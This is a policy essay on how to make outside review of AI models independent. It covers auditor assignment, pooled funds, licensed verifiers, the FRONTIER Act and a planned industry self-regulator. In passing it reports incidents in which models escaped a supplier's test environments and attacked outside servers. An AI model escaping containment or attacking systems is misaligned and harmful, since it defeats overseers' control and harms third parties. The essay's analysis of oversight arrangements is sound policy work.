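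### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether reviewers report more honestly when the company under review doesn't choose or pay them. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories had to submit an audit every year.

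Normally each factory hired its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The formal rules looked strict, since auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

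The experiment covered 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the rules changed as follows:

- The research team assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

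The colleges also rechecked a sample of the other factories without warning their auditors, and found that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Such false reports were about 80% less common under the new rules. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared audits by the same firm under both sets of rules in the same year. The new rules therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than attracting more honest ones.

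Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expect the parts to depend on one another, because higher pay without rechecks wouldn't stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and with rechecks alone, factories would still prefer lenient auditors. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries.

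### How far the result applies to AI testing

AI evaluators face similar pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavorable report. Four differences make it uncertain whether the same reform would work as well for AI evaluators.

A second team could repeat the Gujarat auditors' measurements. The median recheck took place ten days after the audit and used the same equipment and procedures. Reviewers can recheck an AI score in this way, but they have no instrument that measures whether a model is safe to release.

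False reports were also common in Gujarat. If an auditor filed ten false readings, there was an 89% chance that the colleges would recheck at least one. But a containment failure that affects one run in 10,000 would usually not appear in a 20% sample of a few hundred runs.

Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Only a few dozen organizations worldwide evaluate AI, and an expert in biological risks can't easily replace an expert in hacking.

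The Gujarat regulator could have a factory's electricity cut off. But a more honest AI evaluation may change little if no authority acts on it and the developer can refuse the evaluator access next time.

The result probably applies best to containment rules, because whether a test environment could reach the internet is a matter of fact, like a pollution reading, and a second engineer can check it within hours. An operator that expected unannounced checks on a fifth of its environments would have good reason to check them all itself.

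### What outside reviewers want

Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still depend on developers for access to their models and products. METR has disclosed that having access to unreleased models and free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship", NPR reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A company can replace an evaluator that demands more time with one that doesn't.

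Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluators who work inside the company, and Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's products in another part of its business with Anthropic. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention this. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better in the long term.

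Publicity can give evaluators an incentive to make their findings sound dramatic. A frightening result attracts more attention than a reassuring one, and donors who worry about AI may give more after reading it. For-profit evaluators can benefit too, as more companies look for someone to test their models. A nonprofit that needs access from a developer can therefore have this incentive as well as one to go easy on the developer. The two won't necessarily cancel out, because the nonprofit can avoid criticizing the company while still describing the technology in alarming terms.

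A rival has a strong motive to look for faults, as Cohere's study shows, but it may also exaggerate them or use its access to learn secrets. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Some observers doubt that such fierce competitors would agree.

Critics have also attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. Many people in that movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, consider AI a serious threat to humanity. The critics worry that someone who already believes AI is extremely dangerous may choose tests that confirm it, or read an ambiguous log in the most alarming way.

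According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives object that the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR has disclosed that it shares a research center with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

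METR replies that it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluating its models. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

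These replies are reasonable but limited. Refusing developers' money doesn't remove the influence of friendship or belief, but banning everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. The two criticisms also imply opposite errors, since a reviewer who fears AI would tend to overstate a danger and one close to a company would tend to understate it. Critics would have a stronger case if they could point to a finding the evidence doesn't support.

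METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. A stricter rule might suit investigations of a particular company. Anyone with a close personal tie to that company would be barred from investigating it but could still investigate others.

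## Which arrangements could make review independent?

A conflict-of-interest policy can keep people close to a developer off an investigation, but it doesn't settle who hires the investigators, which records they can demand or whether anyone has to act on their report. Five arrangements would settle these questions in different ways. Embedded evaluators and public testing institutes already operate, while pooled funds, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) and an industry self-regulator exist mostly as proposals or laws not yet fully in effect.

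| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer can see | What it can order | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Donors (METR) or the developer (Accenture) | The developer | Much of what one developer's staff can see | Nothing | Nobody |
| Pooled fund, as proposed | AI companies, through compulsory fees | The fund's administrator | Whatever the approved plan for the evaluation requires | Nothing, though the fund can pay for a second test | An arbitration body on access, other reviewers on findings |
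| Government-designated IVOs, under the FRONTIER Act bill | The developer | The developer, from licensed candidates | One developer's unredacted records, at any time | Nothing, but it can ask the government to restrict a model | For government orders, a hearing and then the courts |
| Industry self-regulator, as planned | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
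| Public testing institute, such as UK AISI | Taxpayers | The government | What developers agree to share | A halt to its own tests | No special body |

### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedding an evaluator is the fastest of the five arrangements because it requires only a contract. METR was working inside Anthropic the month after the company promised to embed an evaluator.

The developer still picks the evaluator, sets the terms and can end access, which may discourage criticism. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, signed a public statement against Anthropic in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that many safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. He didn't name the groups, so outsiders can't check his claim.

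A state could make embedding compulsory, and a developer couldn't dismiss a monitor whom the state had appointed. A report commissioned by California's governor in November proposes independent monitors at AI developers, along with emergency shutdown orders. According to Hashim and colleagues, the governor-elect has said that from January he will work with the legislature on the report's recommendations.

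Even a compulsory monitor might not get the records of a developer's testing supplier. For example, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system from an outside company and depended on that company to answer requests for data. When the state's auditor asked for records, the agency failed to provide complete and credible ones in time.

### A fund that pays and assigns the reviewer

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes to take both the choice and the payment away from the company under review. A law would make AI companies pay fees into a fund in advance. An administrator would collect the money, choose a qualified reviewer for each evaluation and pay the bill. Neither companies nor reviewers would have a role in governing the administrator, and a public body would approve its budget and fees. (The proposal comes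 from people who work for evaluation organizations, which could gain from such a fund.)

An argument against letting developers choose their reviewers freely comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies competed to be lenient even though the government had designated them. A list of approved AI reviewers could fail in the same way if developers can choose freely from it.

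Under the proposal, a company that objects to a request for records has to suggest an alternative, and an arbitration body makes a final and binding decision. Reviewers who took no part in the original evaluation consider disputes over its findings. If the evidence never arrives, "insufficient evidence" is a valid result, so a company can't get a pass by withholding records.

Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident response, and neither the companies nor the original reviewer could veto its use. This would be useful after a containment failure, when the people who approved the environment have a reason to avoid a second review.

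The precedents are stronger for collecting the money than for assigning the reviewer. Listed American companies pay compulsory fees to support the PCAOB, which inspects their auditors, but each company chooses its own auditor. Drug companies' fees have helped pay for the US government's review of new drugs since 1992, but that reviewer is a public agency. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. The Gujarat experiment remains the best evidence that assignment itself makes reviewers more honest.

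Fees could also burden small developers. A flat fee of $2 million would be 4% of a company's $50 million revenue, but only 0.004% of a larger company's $50 billion. The proposal therefore recommends a sliding scale.

The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. Nobody yet certifies AI evaluators, so an administrator would struggle to tell whether a new one is competent. One remedy in the proposal comes from forensic laboratories, which can mix simulated cases into routine work without telling the analysts. To test someone reviewing containment, an administrator could leave a connection open to a harmless decoy server and see whether the reviewer finds it.

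The proposal would charge companies that develop, deploy or apply AI tools. A supplier of test environments isn't clearly any of these. A legislature would probably have to name these suppliers in the law before the administrator could send a reviewer to one.

### What the laws of 2026 require

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to designate reviewers without changing how they are paid. The details of the state laws here come from *Key Institutional Considerations*.

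| Measure | Status | What it does | Does it reach a platform operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Would-be IVOs must obtain state designation by 2028; no developer has to hire one | Only if the operator wants to be an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Only if the operator counts as an auditor |
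| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have a yearly outside audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | The state may select up to five IVOs for a voluntary pilot | Not obviously, since the IVOs assess AI systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026; under revision | The largest developers would need a licensed IVO | Only indirectly |
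| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

Of the four state laws, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo an audit. California's SB 813 asks prospective independent verification organizations to show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use one.

Connecticut instead rewards companies that pass verification by letting them obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This may persuade companies to volunteer, but the owner of a hacked server might then have to argue in court against a certificate that never covered the test environment.

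The White House Accord covers all four developers whose models escaped from Irregular's environments, along with Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. An outside auditor who asks about testing suppliers could help, but a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. *Key Institutional Considerations* objects that endorsing self-regulation in this way risks devaluing independent verification.

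### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. It places duties on companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and those duties increase with company size. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Roughly five companies meet this definition, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill.

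Each of the five would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in federal court.

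Because each developer chooses and pays its own IVO, the bill needs another safeguard against leniency. It would require the government to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule gives an IVO a good reason to report weaknesses. Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, praises the combination of competing verifiers and revocable licenses. But a developer can reward leniency every year, while the government may discover it only after something goes badly wrong.

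The bill would do little about a fault like Irregular's. A company that supplies test environments but trains no large model has no duties under it. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer wouldn't have to publish a transparency report before sending a model to Irregular. The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the known intrusions in 2026 were far below that threshold.

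Two provisions could help indirectly. The first would require developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model to the government. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but if it covers a model that leaves its test environment, one official might have received reports from all four developers and noticed that they had the same supplier. The second would let an IVO subcontract part of its work if it named the subcontractor in its license application and remained responsible for the result. An operator hired by an IVO would then come under some supervision, but Irregular's customers were the developers themselves.

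*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation and for overriding state safeguards. The July version would have blocked states from imposing new auditing, transparency and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and it was aimed partly at Illinois's law.

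Small developers have less reason to worry, because the thresholds exempt most of them from the expensive duties. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. If training becomes much cheaper, a dangerous model could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

Targeted News Service reports that Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill on November 19, with the full text to follow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would override only weaker state laws and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may help the bill, but any bill that doesn't pass by early January has to start again in the new Congress. If passed, the July version would give officials 180 days to write the licensing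 rules.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that does not need a vote in Congress. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working on the body with the other leading companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

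Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. A draft White House order would have created a public-private regulator, but it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The fullest account of the companies' plan, 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

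According to 李, SAFA would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government already does some model testing at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members of the group doubt that CAISI has enough resources. The companies also haven't said what SAFA could do to a member that breaks a rule.

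As of December 2026, SAFA is best treated as a plan. At least one news aggregator has described it as already launched, but that claim is too weak to rely on without an announcement from the companies or SAFA itself.

SAFA's candidates for science adviser show how few people there are to choose from. They include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's foundation, who also advises CAISI. If Barnes took the job, SAFA would be certifying auditors with the founder of a leading auditor among its senior advisers. She could stay out of decisions about METR, but METR's competitors would still have reason to complain. 李 notes that the group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

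Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will shut out competitors, especially developers of open models. SAFA would help decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need assessment. Meta and many open-model developers would probably be exempt from the first round, which spares them the cost but may leave them without a say in standards they have to meet later.

Competition law is a further risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned of "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). His concern seems to apply most strongly to an agreement to slow releases. A rule that every test environment must pass a connection check is much easier to defend, because it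 costs little and doesn't restrict what anyone can sell.

### How a FINRA case reaches the courts

SAFA is modeled on FINRA, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

1. Complaint. FINRA's enforcement staff file charges, and the firm normally has 25 days to answer. Many firms settle.
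2. Hearing. A hearing officer employed by FINRA and usually two panelists with industry experience hear the evidence. They can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it.
3. Internal appeal. Either side has 25 days to appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which includes people from outside the industry. The council can raise, lower or cancel the penalty, and FINRA's board can choose to review the case as well.
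4. SEC review. The firm has 30 days to take the case to the SEC. The SEC examines the record for itself and asks whether the firm did what FINRA says, whether that broke the rules and whether the penalty is excessive. It can reduce the penalty but not increase it.
5. Court. The firm then has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, which accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

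The first three steps take place inside FINRA, and SAFA could copy them with a well-written contract, but it would need a law to copy the last two.

SAFA would also lack FINRA's power over its members. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models, though it would lose some reputation and perhaps customers who insist on membership. A developer facing a severe penalty might also resign before SAFA imposed it.

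The SEC supervises FINRA's rules as well as its penalties. FINRA must submit most proposed rules to the SEC, and the public can comment before the SEC decides. The SEC can also discipline FINRA for failing to enforce its own rules. Without such a supervisor, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt a weak containment rule together, and nobody would have the authority to reject it.

Courts have treated this supervision as essential. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't use that much government-backed power unsupervised. SAFA might avoid this objection, but only because its power would come from contracts and be much weaker.

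The lack of a supervisor also exposes a self-regulator to competition law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two nonmember brokers, without giving the brokers notice, reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this broke competition law, partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. SAFA would be in a similar position if it told its members to stop using a particular testing supplier, so it should give the supplier notice, reasons and a hearing.

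FINRA's arrangements offer limited recourse to people harmed by a member. An investor can complain to FINRA, and a customer can usually force a broker into arbitration, but neither can appeal if FINRA decides not to bring charges. The shop owner whose server a model attacked isn't anyone's customer, so SAFA would have to create a right to complain that covers her.

### A public testing institute

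Because taxpayers fund a public institute, a government can ask it to examine a risk that no developer would pay to investigate. But institutes like AISI depend on voluntary access to models, and their funding is uncertain. *Key Institutional Considerations* gives political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps as reasons to keep the body that designates reviewers outside government. Salary caps are probably a bigger problem for an institute that does the testing itself, because it competes with AI companies for staff.

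An institute that runs tests also needs its own reviewer. METR's planned review of AISI's July 2026 test shows that a tester can itself be reviewed, though AISI wasn't legally obliged to invite anyone.

### One faulty environment, four developers

If an operator leaves an internet connection open in an environment that four developers will use in the same month, someone should find the fault before the first run, be able to stop the tests, and make sure that the public hears about all four developers at once. In 2026, Anthropic's and Google's disclosures were 50 days apart.

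| Arrangement | Finds the fault before a run | Stops the tests | Requires joint disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Only if the operator lets them check | No | No |
| Pooled fund | Yes, if the law covers operators | No | No, though one oversight body would see all the reports |
| IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | Only if the operator lets them check | Only for a catastrophic risk, through the government | No |
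| Self-regulator | Yes, if members may use only certified environments | Yes, if the contracts allow it | Yes, among its members |
| Public institute | Only in its own environments | Only its own tests | No |

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might notice the same fault at two of the four developers. Its confidentiality agreements would determine whether it could tell either of them about the other. It couldn't order anyone to stop.

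The FRONTIER Act is too slow and too narrow for this case. An IVO would have up to 72 hours to make a referral, and Irregular usually finishes a job within that time. The Secretary's order would apply to a model, so the government would need four orders to stop the use of one environment.

The pooled fund is more likely to work if a legislature includes operators in it. Its administrator could then send someone to check the environment before any developer used it. The proposal would also send every full report to the same oversight body, which could recognize that one fault had caused four incidents. But it would give the public only a statement about each evaluation, and it would not require the companies to disclose on the same day.

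In theory, the self-regulator, SAFA, is the best of these arrangements. Its members could agree to use only operators that let a certified auditor test the network, halt every run after an unexplained outside connection, and name all affected members on the same day. A contract can bind an operator that no current law covers, and members could sign it within months. However, none of SAFA's reported functions goes this far. Meta, one of the four developers in the real case, probably wouldn't be in SAFA's first round of assessments. Google, a founder of SAFA, confirmed its own incidents only after a newspaper reported them.

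I would start with those contract terms, because they don't depend on SAFA. The four developers could have put them in their agreements with Irregular, and a single large customer could insist on the first two. A law would still be needed to cover operators and developers that refuse the terms, and to give people outside the contract a right to complain.

Checking the operator would also make better use of scarce reviewers. If each of four developers had its own team of six, the size of METR's group at Anthropic, the reviews would take 24 people, and possibly none of them would have access to the faulty network. One team at the operator could check that network for all four developers. Spies would have more reason to target this team if it held every developer's transcripts, so it should ask for them only after finding an outside connection.
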